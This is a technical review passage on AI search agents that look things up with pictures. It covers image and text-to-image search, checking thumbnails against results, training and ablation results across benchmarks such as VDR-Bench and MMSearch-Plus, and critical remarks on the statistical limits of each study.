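The agent can use each kind of search three times, so image search alone reaches only the nine closest pages. In one of the paper's examples, the correct page ranks tenth. Because the agent can't retrieve the same page twice, it could also fail if the summary of the correct page leaves out a fact it needs later.

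Wu, Xu and colleagues trained the agent to imitate successful runs and then used reinforcement learning. The reward subtracts 0.5 × (searches made / searches allowed). Their ablations with Qwen3-VL-8B gave these accuracies:

| Version | Encyclopedic VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.6% | 53.4% |
| No training | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| Imitation only | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Two searches of each kind instead of three | 48.2% | 48.7% |
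| One result per search instead of three | 45.9% | 41.7% |
| Four results per search | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 44.2% | 43.7% |
| GRPO with more room to raise probabilities | 49.7% | 50.2% |

The full system's training method treats each run as a unit and adjusts the size of the update based on the number of searches, which improves on the modified GRPO by about 3 points. A simpler change produced the larger gain by letting a single update raise the probability of good actions more than it could lower the probability of bad ones.

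No experiment removes the exclusion list, so its contribution is unknown. Wu, Xu and colleagues show that the agent often stops searching too soon. When the first round found no correct page, the agent usually searched again. After two rounds, 51.2% of the questions still lacked a correct page, and the agent had stopped searching on most of these (43.8% of all questions). They attribute this to the reward's penalty for searching and to the difficulty of judging whether a page about an obscure subject is the right one.

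ProMSA, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its base, scored 49.2% on InfoSeek, compared with 39.7% for MMSearch-R1. MMSearch-R1 had to use a local search system instead of its original web search, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

### When the clues are small details

Naming one thing in the picture is rarely enough to answer a question in MMSearch-Plus. Tao and colleagues took still frames from online videos, and figures and tables from research papers, choosing ones that a Google image search couldn't directly identify. They then asked about something outside the picture, such as a person out of view or what happened next.

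One question shows a 2025 concert and asks when the singer performed. No single clue would make a good query, so the agent has to combine tiny lettering, the singer's appearance, the festival's branding and a stage prop to identify the festival and date, then find the official schedule.

Tao and colleagues tested four models from 2025:

| Search allowed | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
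|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 10.3% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Results of one image search supplied | 19.3% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| Text search only | 37.0% | – | – | – |
| Text and image search | 36.0% | – | 23.8% | 6.1% |
| Both, with marked regions to crop | 37.6% | 35.4% | 27.7% | 7.1% |

People with a browser and up to 20 minutes per question scored 22.8%. Qwen did worse when it controlled the search than when it received image results, partly because it could not use the tools reliably. It made 421 invalid image-search calls on 45 of the questions.

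The more capable models mostly put visual details into words and searched with text. When a picture contained writing, o3 read it and relied on text search in 8 of 10 sampled runs, and Gemini did so in 7 of 10. Models can rely too much on text search. On the easier questions, o3 scored 63.8% when it was given image search results but 54.3% when it chose its own searches. Tao and colleagues examined ten questions that o3 got right only with the supplied results, and found that it had not tried an image search on nine of them when choosing its own searches.

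They also sorted the errors Gemini made when it had both kinds of search. In 51.1% of these errors, Gemini found no relevant information, which they attributed to noisy or overly specific queries. Another 11.5% were hallucinations, in which Gemini chose the wrong event from memory and either didn't search or dismissed evidence against its answer.

### Searching for pictures with words

Some facts appear in photographs but not in any article. Suppose a user asks, "How many propeller blades did the first version of this aircraft have?" and no page gives the number. The agent can run a text-to-image search for "Supermarine Spitfire prototype 1936" and count the blades in the results.

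A text query for finding an image should describe the picture the agent needs, which may look quite different from the one the user supplied. *ARK* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model work out what background knowledge the question assumes, decide what must be visible in the ideal picture, and condense that into a short search query.

The method works best when words can single out one picture or event. A painting's title, a film poster or a dated ceremony is usually specific enough, but "a panorama of a bay" could match thousands of photographs. Yin and colleagues tested for this while building ModalSearcher. They searched for three pictures with each description and accepted the description only if at least two of the pictures showed the same main content.

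A model made these judgements, and it agreed with people on 103 of 116 descriptions. In the other 13 cases, it accepted descriptions that people considered too vague, so some of the accepted pictures may be hard to find again.

### How ModalSearcher learned to search

To teach ModalSearcher when to use each of its four tools (the three kinds of search and page reading), Yin and colleagues generated about 19,400 questions in three steps:

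1. They built a network of 35,000 Wikipedia articles and about as many pictures. Articles link to related articles and to pictures that words can reliably find. Pictures link to articles about the people and things they show.
2. They picked random paths of one to four links. One path runs from a photograph of a theatre to the film on the poster outside, *The Twilight Saga: Eclipse*, and on to a picture from its Los Angeles premiere.
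3. They wrote a question about the end of the path, in this case the colour of Robert Pattinson's suit, and worked backwards, replacing names with clues. The finished question mentions Pattinson and Los Angeles but not the film.

The answer is maroon. The agent has to work out that it should look for a picture, because the question doesn't include that instruction. For a question about a picture at the end of a path, a checking model had to answer correctly in all three attempts with the picture and fail at least once without it.

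GPT-5.4 was then given the path and answer as hints and produced example runs. Qwen3-VL-8B learned to imitate these and other runs on questions from two existing datasets, about 16,000 runs in all. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on 5,900 more questions. A correct answer earned 90% of the reward and valid tool calls earned 10%, with no penalty for searching.

The table compares it with other models that had search tools. Yin and colleagues built ModalSearch-Bench in the same way as the training questions, while the other two tests are independent:

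| Test set | Qwen3-VL-8B | ModalSearcher-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisBrowse-Bench | 13.6% | 33.4% | 51.5% |
| BrowseComp-V3 | 5.5% | 21.3% | 26.2% |
| ModalSearch-Bench | 13.5% | 45.8% | 60.9% |

With tools, the model averaged 27.7% over four test sets before training, 44.4% after imitation learning and 49.4% after reinforcement learning. Without tools, it averaged 14.0% before training and 14.4% after, so training taught it to search and use evidence rather than teaching it new facts.

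To see whether pictures in the middle of a path matter, Yin and colleagues trained three versions by imitation on 7,000 questions each:

| Pictures in the training questions | VisBrowse-Bench | MMSearch | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the path | 26.6% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| Only at the start | 21.3% | 63.6% | 45.0% |
| None | 19.5% | 58.7% | 41.0% |

Training the model to find new pictures improved its score on VisBrowse-Bench but made no real difference on MMSearch, where the user's picture is usually the only one needed. Part of the improvement on VisBrowse-Bench may be chance, since the finished model's score there has a margin of error of about ±3 points.

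### Measuring a query apart from the answer

A model's final answer is an unreliable measure of its query, because the model can misread the page after a good query or guess correctly after a bad one. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues therefore scored queries separately by comparing their wording with a human-written query. They averaged two scores: BLEU-1, which counts shared words, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps.

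If the person wrote "Who designed the Supermarine Spitfire?", the good query "Supermarine Spitfire designer" would score about 42 out of 100, while "Who designed the Hawker Hurricane?" would score 60 despite naming the wrong plane. In the actual results, GPT-4o scored 46.8 and people scored 43.7, even though people answered more of the questions correctly. Because good queries vary widely, Jiang and colleagues gave this score little weight in the total.

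Later measures are based on what a query finds. Besides the ranking score in *BRIDGE*, researchers use recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search returns. *GRASP* (2026) calculates recall over the combined results of an agent's queries, which suits questions that need several searches but also favours agents that search more. *Question's Gambit* calculates it separately for documents the engine returned, those the agent saw in preview and those it opened or cited. If the right page appears in the results but the agent never opens it, the problem wasn't the query. Calculating recall requires a list of the relevant documents, which nobody has for most questions on the open web.

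Other measures concern how models revise their queries. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) groups searches that have the same purpose, then checks how much their results overlap and how often a later search succeeds after an earlier one failed. Yin and colleagues count a text-to-image search as repeated if it has the same purpose as another. On 200 questions that required new pictures, training reduced the share of repeated searches from 70.8% to 51.6%. After training, the model searched at least once for 73.6% of the needed pictures, up from 19.1%, though these searches may not have returned the right pictures.

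*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that agents tested on 366 questions answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they found the right evidence and 2.2% of the time when they didn't. Agents that repeated queries were slightly less likely to find the evidence, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between agents. When agents disagreed on an answer, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average, probably because an agent that finds the evidence early can stop.

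## Reading and checking what a search returns

When an agent searches for "Supermarine Spitfire designer", it can tell from reading each result whether the result is about the Spitfire. The results of a reverse image search are harder to check. Suppose the agent searches with a photograph of a Spitfire and the top match is a page about the Hawker Hurricane. The page is accurate and its title, picture and text all agree, so the agent can tell that it is about the wrong plane only by comparing the two pictures.

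Yin and colleagues treat this comparison as a separate step when they build training questions for ModalSearcher. A model first suggests as many names as it can for what a picture shows. It then finds a Wikipedia article for each name and compares pictures to check that the article is about the same thing. An agent that skips the last step may choose a good article about a different plane from the one in the picture.

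Search results about a close relative of the pictured object are a particular risk. *From Web to Pixels* (2026) includes a prompt that has an AI model reject a proposed name if the evidence supports only a sibling model or a related series, and then suggest one or two further searches. Under that rule, a page about the Seafire, the Spitfire's naval version, would not confirm that a photograph shows a Spitfire.

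Sathish and colleagues examined MMSearch-R1's runs and found that nearly 45% of the search results were irrelevant. Even when the agent had sent a suitable query and the results contained relevant evidence, it answered incorrectly more than 28% of the time.

### What each kind of result lets a model check

| Result | What the model can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Page title | Which name the page uses | Whether the page shows the same plane |
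| Page address | Whether the source is a museum, a shop or a forum | Whether the page shows the same plane |
| Thumbnail | Whether the overall shape matches | Small details, such as a serial number |
| Another model's verdict on the match | Whether that model saw a match | Whether that model was right |
| Page summary | Facts about the plane that the page names | Anything that appears only in the page's pictures |
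| Full-size picture | Markings, lettering, the number of propeller blades | The plane's name, if the picture has no caption |

These tools commonly return thumbnails. The image search that Chng and colleagues use, for example, returns five titles with thumbnails. But a model can skip the thumbnail and use only the title. Returning more material doesn't always help, either. Yu and colleagues found that extra titles improved M3Searcher's performance, while extra pictures reduced it.

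### Comparing the pictures before using the page

*SimpleSearch-VL*, which researchers at Southeast University and the Chinese company Ant Group released in June 2026, makes the comparison an explicit step. Its image search returns a thumbnail, title and address for each match, with an instruction to compare the thumbnails with the searched region first. The agent should visit a page if its thumbnail and title fit, and should not rely on a result whose thumbnail doesn't match. With the Spitfire photograph, the agent would see that the Hurricane's wings are the wrong shape and move on to the next match.

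The researchers taught the model this habit by editing example runs:

1. They collected factual questions with a single checkable answer and dropped those that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, could answer without tools.
2. The same model attempted the remaining questions with tools, in up to ten turns each. The researchers kept the runs that made real use of the tools and ended in the right answer.
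3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected runs with unsupported answers, pointless searches or a weak link between the picture and the answer. In the others, it rewrote the reasoning and final answer but left the tool calls and results unchanged. The new reasoning had to compare the thumbnails with the searched region before trusting a title or address.

This produced 5,193 runs. Because the tool calls stayed the same, the rewritten reasoning could only explain steps that the original model had already taken. The examples therefore show what a check looks like, but no check in them changed what the agent did next.

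Two sizes of Qwen3-VL were trained to imitate these runs, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 questions. The reward was 1 point for a right answer and 0.5 for correct formatting. There was no reward for comparing pictures, so reinforcement learning reinforced this habit only where it led to more right answers.

The 8-billion-parameter model's average score over six test sets rose from about 49% to 65% (15.8 points), and the 30-billion-parameter model's rose from about 53% to 69% (16.0 points). The untrained models had the same tools, so the gains come from training. Nearly half of the training questions came from LiveVQA, which is also one of the test sets. This overlap doesn't explain the improvement, because the smaller model gained an average of 15.7 points on the four test sets that supplied no training questions.

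### How much the picture check contributes

To measure the effect of checking, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on both the original and the rewritten runs. They also took the thumbnails away from the finished models that had learned from the rewritten runs:

| Training runs | Thumbnails at test time | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 61.0% | 64.9% |
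| Rewritten | Yes | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Rewritten | No | 61.9% | 66.1% |

Rewriting the runs raised the average score over four test sets by 3.4 points after imitation and 4.9 after reinforcement learning. Removing the thumbnails then lowered it by 2.5 and 3.7 points. Without thumbnails, the models trained on rewritten runs averaged only about a point more than those trained on the originals, which suggests that most of the benefit of rewriting depends on seeing the pictures.

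The researchers didn't test how the models trained on the original runs perform without thumbnails. If those models had lost just as much, thumbnails would help whether or not a model's training included explicit checks. A stronger model did the rewriting, which also covered text evidence, so some of the 3.4 points may reflect better reasoning in general. A model that has always had thumbnails may also do worse without them than one that learned to work with titles alone.

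The test sets were small, and three of the four had only 100 questions each. Most of the gain from rewriting after imitation came from BrowseComp-VL, where accuracy rose from 36% to 48%. Accuracy on FVQA fell from 72% to 70%. Removing thumbnails had its clearest effect on MMSearch, where the fully trained model's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 71.3%, a difference of about ten of the 171 questions with pictures.

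### Who summarises the page

After choosing a page, an agent has to extract the relevant facts from it. Web pages can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so many systems have a second model summarise them. In *SimpleSearch-VL*, the agent's own model writes a summary of at most five sentences that includes anything that helps with its current goal.

The agent averaged 69.8% with its own summaries, 67.9% with summaries from an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B and 67.2% with those from the 30-billion-parameter version. The researchers think the model learned during training to write the summaries it needs. The outside models weren't trained this way, so the result doesn't show that an agent is generally better at summarising than a separate model trained for the job. The differences of about two points are also uncertain because the samples are small.

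The practical advantage is clearer, because running the agent on two machines was 28.5% faster than running it on one and an 8-billion-parameter summariser on the other.

### Two errors that a picture check can't catch

The researchers describe two failures. In the first, the picture only suggested songwriting, and the image search returned general pages about it. The agent then searched for inductions into the Songwriters Hall of Fame and answered Taylor Swift, when the expected answer was Ben Peters. Comparing thumbnails can't help much here, because many pictures of songwriting look alike and none identifies the person. The agent would have done better to treat the picture as too vague to identify anyone from.

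In the second, the agent correctly identified the musician Dan Reeder from a sticker and found the track lists of *Smithereens* and *little bitty songs*. It had to name the song that appears on both, but it answered "Gin Tonic" instead of "Fun Campfire Song". The mistake was therefore in comparing the text of the two lists.

### Leaving the comparison to a second model

The search tool can also make the comparison. In *Neos* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a small second model compares the query picture with each match and labels the match as a visual match, a partial match, no match or insufficient evidence. The agent receives the labels, short descriptions and addresses as text. Its instructions warn that such summaries don't prove what a picture contains, and it can fetch a picture to inspect it directly.

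The agent's accuracy depends partly on the quality of this second model. He and colleagues kept the finished agent the same and replaced the second model, an untrained Qwen3.5-9B, with a version trained alongside the agent. Accuracy rose by 4.5 to 6.6 points on three test sets. Only part of this gain comes from comparing pictures, because the second model also summarises pages and ranks the results of text-to-image search. In a separate test with an untrained 35-billion-parameter agent, removing the ability to fetch pictures lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 3.7 points, so a written verdict doesn't fully replace looking at the picture.

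Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLSMITH*, put more of the work into the tool. Their image search takes ten matches from Google Lens and passes them, with their thumbnails and the query picture, to Qwen3-VL-8B. That model does three things:

- It reorders the matches by how likely each is to show the same subject.
- It keeps the most useful ones.
- It writes three to five sentences on what the matches suggest about the subject.

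If no match is useful, it outputs the reason and a suggested next step, such as cropping the picture. One weakness is that the summary draws on all ten matches, including the rejected ones. If six of the ten showed Hurricanes, facts about the Hurricane could still reach the agent.

Sun and colleagues don't measure reranking and summarising on their own. Image search is one of eight basic tools in their system, and ToolSmith's main purpose is to add more. GPT-5 reads records of failed runs and writes new tools as computer programs, which then have to pass a trial run and a code review. These are the average accuracies on ten test sets that played no part in creating the tools:

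| Agent | No tools | Eight basic tools | Basic and generated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 26.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.4% | 31.3% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | 39.8% | 42.2% |

The basic tools added about 9 to 11 points, and the generated ones added another 1.3 to 3.0. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.2 points from the generated tools on test questions from the three datasets that had supplied the failed runs.

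Some of the generated tools check results more carefully. In one example, an agent with only the basic tools had to identify an election from a map and relied on a Reddit thread about 1968. A generated tool ranked a Wikipedia page about the 1996 election above that thread. Other generated tools did harm, either because Google Lens returned a similar-looking but wrong subject or because the agent trusted the tool over a correct result it already had. Performance also depends on which model writes the tools. With tools written by Qwen3-VL-8B instead of GPT-5, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 48.5% on MMSearch, below the 51.5% it scored with the basic tools alone.

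### Marking each result as useful or useless

Sathish and colleagues train the agent itself to filter results. After every search, the agent writes a list of ones and zeros, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, to mark which results are useful, and gives a brief reason. During training, GPT-5 is given the right answer and marks the same results, and the agent gets a higher reward when its marks match GPT-5's. This part of the reward counts only if the agent's final answer is right.

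They compared this with having GPT-5 filter the queries and results when the agent answers, without seeing the right answer:

| Version | FVQA-test | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid needless searches | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| With GPT-5 filtering queries and results | 60.6% | 58.3% |
| Trained to mark results itself | 64.2% | 64.1% |

GPT-5's filtering added only 0.7 and 1.3 points over the version in the first row, though Sathish and colleagues call the gain large. Training the agent to do its own filtering added 4.3 and 7.1 points. This training also rewarded the agent for recognising which of its proposed queries were useful, so better filtering may not be the only reason for the gain. The agent also used fewer of its allowed searches.

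An agent searching with a picture needs to check both that a result is useful for the question and that its picture matches. For example, a page about the Hurricane can look very useful for a question about who designed a plane, even if the picture shows a different plane.

### Keeping returned pictures in view

An agent may need a picture again several turns after finding it. Many systems pass on only text from earlier results, so any visual detail the text doesn't describe is lost. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent project, saves every returned picture under a fixed name and keeps showing it to the model. The agent can go back to the picture, crop it, search with it or cite it in the answer.

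They tested the trained agent, which uses the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with and without returned pictures in later turns. Its tools were otherwise the same:

| Test set | Pictures kept | Pictures withheld |
|---|---|---|
| VisTarget-Bench | 30.2% | 10.4% |
| MMSearch-Plus | 37.8% | 23.3% |
| MMSearch | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| SimpleVQA | 77.7% | 73.0% |
| LiveVQA | 81.1% | 79.4% |
| Average of eight | 56.0% | 46.9% |

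The loss was greatest where the answer depended on a picture found during the search, and small on LiveVQA, where the user's own picture is often enough. The agent had trained with returned pictures, so withholding them may reduce its performance more than it would for a model trained to work from text. The experiment also withheld web page pictures and the agent's own crops, not just image search matches.

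Results from Kimi K2.6, an open model that hadn't trained with Liu and colleagues' system, are consistent with this. Kimi scored 33.8% on VisTarget-Bench with that system and 20.0% with Hermes, another agent system, which returns results as text. But the two systems differ in other ways too, and Kimi did slightly better with Hermes on MMSearch-Plus.

### A test of finding the right picture

Liu and colleagues built VisTarget-Bench to tell whether an agent failed to find a picture or failed to read it. Each of its 150 questions depends on a particular picture that the agent doesn't have at the start. For one question, the agent must use descriptions of a Belgian immunologist and a 2003 review article to find a diagram in the article, then name the main colour of the receptor parts inside the cell membrane. Kimi with Hermes answered grey, while the trained agent found the diagram and correctly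 answered green.

The agent has to give an answer and cite the picture that supports it. A model then compares the cited picture with the intended one. The results at each stage of training were:

| Stage | Right answers | Answers citing a found picture | Cited picture was the intended one | Right answer when it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 1.3% | – | – |
| After imitation | 24.0% | 14.0% | 47.6% | 70.0% |
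| After reinforcement learning | 30.2% | 20.7% | 87.1% | 77.8% |

The last two columns are based on few answers. After reinforcement learning, the percentages correspond to 31 answers that cited a picture, 27 of which cited the intended one. Of those 27, 21 were right. The agent answered about 45 questions correctly in all, so more than half of its right answers didn't cite the intended picture. It may have seen the picture and not cited it, or found the answer another way. The test therefore shows that an agent can have the right picture and still misread it, but it doesn't reliably measure how often the agent found the picture.

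Some of the training data was made in nearly the same way as the test, which may favour the trained agent. This was true of only 5.5% of the example runs it learned to imitate, but 37.2% of the questions used for reinforcement learning. The rest came from other teams' public datasets. Even so, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model of similar size, scored 36.2% in the same system without this training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3%.

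The final gain also depends on how training handles runs that break down. Liu and colleagues let the agent retry an overlong reply, send it an error message after a faulty tool call, and exclude runs from training if they exceed the overall time or length limits. With ordinary reinforcement learning instead, the agent scored 9.8% on VisTarget-Bench, lower than after imitation alone.

### What checking costs

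Comparing thumbnails takes little compute. In *SimpleSearch-VL*, a thumbnail usually has fewer than 100,000 pixels and arrives with the search results, so checking it takes no extra call. Skipping the check can use more compute, because the agent may then read several pages about the wrong thing.

Keeping images in the model's context uses more tokens. In Liu and colleagues' system, one reverse image search can return five thumbnails of up to 512 tokens each, or 2,560 in total. Four such searches would use nearly a third of the 32,768 tokens allowed for a whole run. The system built by He and colleagues avoids this by showing the agent an image only on request, but each request takes another call, and a second model has to run alongside the agent.

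The number of calls can still fall with training. The agent in *Neos* went from 29.7 calls per run to 20.2, mostly because text searches fell from about 18 per run to 9. Page visits stayed at about six.

The image searches themselves can be expensive. *NoteVQA* (2026) allows its agent only one reverse image search per question, partly because of the cost, so the agent can't check a doubtful match by searching again with a crop. *SimpleSearch-VL* reduces the cost by storing results and reusing them when a new crop overlaps enough with an earlier one:

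overlap = area shared by the two boxes / total area they cover together

If a new crop's overlap with an earlier one is at least 0.7, the agent gets the stored results. Late in training, this cut the cost of further image searches to almost nothing. But the agent may also get stored results for a slightly wider or tighter crop when a new search would have found something new.

Reading pages costs much more. Sathish and colleagues used eight A100 chips to run the 32-billion-parameter model that summarised them. One training run could involve 10,000 to 25,000 text searches. Storing and reusing results cut the cost of these searches by up to 40%.

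ToolSmith adds less overhead. Generating its 264 tools with GPT-5 cost $41.44 and took just under three hours. For each question, the agent receives descriptions of the ten most relevant tools, which add about 2,000 tokens even if it uses none of them. The agent used a generated tool on only 16.3% of the questions in the ten unfamiliar test sets.

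## When image search adds little or nothing

An image search may not improve the answer, even when it returns the right page and the model reads it correctly. The model may have already recognised the plane in a photo as a Spitfire, or the question may describe the plane so fully that a text search would find it. The search might also identify the plane correctly without answering the user's question.

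In February 2026, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, measured what each kind of search adds. They gave the same models the same questions with no search, whole-image search, text search or both. The questions came from five existing test sets and their own, VDR-Bench, which has 2,000 questions. These are the accuracies for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Test set | No search | Whole-image search | Text search | Both |
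|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 69.7% | 75.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| LiveVQA | 60.3% | 64.3% | 72.7% | 76.3% |
| FVQA | 60.7% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 75.7% |
| BrowseComp-VL | 43.1% | 42.6% | 49.9% | 52.9% |
| MMSearch | 39.8% | 50.3% | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| VDR-Bench | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 10.6% |

Whole-image search alone raised scores by 10.5 points on MMSearch and 1.6 on VDR-Bench, and lowered them by 0.5 on BrowseComp-VL. The last two changes are tiny. The BrowseComp-VL loss is about two of 399 questions. Gemini's VDR-Bench scores are consistent with a sample of 500 questions, which would make the gain eight questions.

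Image search can also look less useful than it is when an agent has nothing else, because it mainly supplies a name. BrowseComp-VL questions take several steps of research, so the name is only a starting point. Subtracting the scores gives what whole-image search added by itself and what it added to a model that already had text search:

| Test set | Gemini, by itself | Gemini, added to text search | Qwen3-VL-30B, by itself | Qwen3-VL-30B, added to text search |
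|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | +5.6 | +7.4 | +11.4 | +21.7 |
| LiveVQA | +4.0 | +3.6 | +5.6 | +9.4 |
| FVQA | +6.0 | +6.4 | +19.0 | +28.7 |
| BrowseComp-VL | −0.5 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +9.1 |
| MMSearch | +10.5 | +12.3 | +17.6 | +25.8 |
| VDR-Bench | +1.6 | +5.2 | +1.4 | +0.2 |

On most of the older test sets, image search helped more when the model could also look up facts about the name it had found. The smaller Qwen model gained more than Gemini, probably because it recognised fewer pictures unaided. On VDR-Bench, the Qwen model gained almost nothing from image search, whether or not it could look up those facts.

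### Clues in the question and copies on the web

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons why the older test sets measure image search poorly. One is that the wording of a question can give the answer away. Suppose a user shows a photo of a Spitfire and asks, "Who designed this British fighter, which has elliptical wings and first flew in March 1936?" A text search for those details would find the plane without the picture.

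Text search alone often did as well as image search, and for Gemini it did better on four of the five older test sets. Tongyi-DeepResearch, a research model that reads only text, was given a written caption in place of each picture. With text search, its accuracy on MMSearch rose from 14.6% to 45.0%.

Neither result isolates the effect of the question's wording. Gemini could still see the picture when it searched for text, so it could identify the subject of the picture and put the name in its query. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote the captions given to Tongyi-DeepResearch and may have named the subject in them. A cleaner test would provide the question and text search without a picture or caption.

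The other reason is that near-identical copies of the pictures are often online. If a test question uses a press photograph, an image search can return the article it appeared in, with a headline that names the event. A user's own photograph has no such copy, so the search has to match the subject to pictures taken from other angles and in different light.

The gains from a single whole-image search on older test sets are consistent with this. But Zeng and colleagues didn't count how many results were copies, so some of the gains may come from other pictures of the same thing.

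They designed VDR-Bench to avoid both problems:

1. A model selected detailed pictures with several things in them.
2. Annotators cropped out an object, logo, landmark or person and ran an image search on the crop.
3. A model and then people checked the names in the results. The people also made sure that a search with the whole picture wouldn't easily reveal them.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simple question about each named thing. The researchers extended it by following links in a database of facts, for instance from a company's logo to the city where it has its headquarters.
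5. People removed questions that a model could answer from the wording or from memory.

Whole-image search adds little on VDR-Bench, partly because the annotators chose questions on which it would fail. This makes the benchmark a good test of harder searches, but the 1.6-point gain measured on it doesn't show how much image search helps with an ordinary photograph with one clear subject.

### When text search lowers the score

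Text search alone also lowered some scores. On SimpleVQA, Gemini's score fell by 2.4 points and Qwen3-VL-30B's by 8.0. Gemini's score on VDR-Bench fell from 8.2% to 5.4%, or 14 fewer correct answers.

A likely cause is that the models searched for the wrong name and then relied on the pages they found. Qwen's results support this explanation. Its accuracy on SimpleVQA fell from 56.3% to 48.3% with text search, then rose to 70.0% when it could also search with the picture. The fixed pipelines that Yu and colleagues tested caused similar drops in accuracy, especially in models that could already answer many of the questions without searching.

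### Searching with crops, repeatedly

Zeng and colleagues then let the models search with crops of the image as well as text. On the same 500 VDR-Bench questions, Gemini's score rose from 10.6% with whole-image and text search to 16.2%, and Qwen3-VL-30B's rose from 6.0% to 17.2%. The setup with crops also allowed several rounds of searching, so the crops may not account for the whole difference.

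PixSearch can search with a whole picture, regions of it, or text. When Kim and colleagues removed whole-picture queries, its accuracy fell only slightly. The loss was mainly on photographs that didn't come from wearable cameras. The surroundings in those photographs can help with the search.

*OpenVLHarness* (2026) shows why one attempt may not be enough. An agent had to identify a bottle on a shelf full of similar ones, and a search with the whole picture failed. Reading the text in a tight crop produced only a date, but an image search with the same crop returned the right product, a face spray, as its second match.

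To make models keep trying, Zeng and colleagues used a method they call multi-turn visual forcing. It involves no training. The model first has to search with regions of different sizes, and then reason from the evidence it finds. The table gives accuracy on VDR-Bench, followed by a second measure, entity recall, on a separate sample of 500 questions:

| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, crops and text | Accuracy, forced | Entity recall, crops and text | Entity recall, forced |
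|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2% | 16.2% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 19.2% | 26.6% | 14.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.6% | 13.2% | 20.6% | 8.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8% | 17.2% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.8% | 21.2% | 27.4% | 17.6% | 28.4% |

Forcing nearly doubled Gemini's accuracy. The other gains are smaller, and three are uncertain because only Gemini and Qwen3-VL-30B appear to have answered the same questions with and without forcing. The scores for individual subjects work out to whole numbers of questions only if the accuracy columns mix two samples.

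Entity recall measures whether a run found the things it needed to find. Each question has a list of them, such as a building, its architect and the architect's birthplace. For question i, the score is

Sᵢ = 1 if a judge model decides that the run's searches covered the list, and 0 otherwise

The table gives the average of these scores. A run that finds most of the list can still score 0, even though "recall" usually means the share of items found.

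Models that found more of the right entities also answered more questions correctly. But on the separate sample, Gemini with ordinary cropped search answered 18.8% of the questions correctly with an entity recall of only 13.0%. So at least 5.8% of its answers were right even though the judge hadn't found the full chain in its searches. Gemini may have filled the gaps from memory or guessed.

Forcing isn't always an option. NoteVQA, for example, allows only one image search per question.

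### Are knowledgeable models lazy?

With ordinary cropped search, Qwen3-VL-235B scored higher than GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to "lazy search". They think models that know a lot rely on memory and reasoning in words and avoid the search tools, while models that know less use them better.

The differences between the models are too small to support this. Qwen led GPT-5 by 2.0 points, or ten questions in 500, and the two models may have answered different questions. On the separate sample, the scores were 20.8% and 20.4%, a difference of two questions. Each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

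The ranking doesn't fit the explanation well, either. Without search, Qwen3-VL-235B answered more of these questions correctly than Gemini or Claude, so it didn't have less relevant knowledge than they did. Claude scored lowest with search. A later test by Yin and colleagues gave the general models the same tools, and GPT-5 scored 22.3% on VDR-Bench, Gemini 18.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B 17.1%.

The better evidence for lazy search is that forcing the models to search raised Gemini's score by 13.8 points and Qwen3-VL-30B's by only 4.0 on the same questions. We would expect this if Gemini could search well but often didn't. However, forcing also changed how the models searched, by making them try image regions of different sizes. Zeng and colleagues didn't report how many searches any model made, which would be the most direct check.

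Zhang and colleagues did count tool calls on the 169 questions of VisBrowse-Bench. They also tested models without tools, with text search and page visits, and with three image tools added: image search, text-to-image search and cropping. Here are six of their eleven models with results for all three set-ups, ordered by accuracy without tools:

| Model | No tools | Text search | Image tools added | Image searches as a share of all calls |
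|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 32.5% | 37.9% | 39.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.2% | 42.6% | 47.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 23.7% | 38.5% | 40.2% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.3% | 21.9% | 41.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.0% | 23.7% | 18.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.0% |

The table gives only mixed support for the idea that more knowledgeable models, those near the top, use image search less. Gemini 3.0 Flash fits this pattern, but Claude Opus 4.6 used image search often and Qwen3-VL-235B never used it. Zhang and colleagues believe that knowledgeable models tend to reason only from text, but they base this on individual examples.

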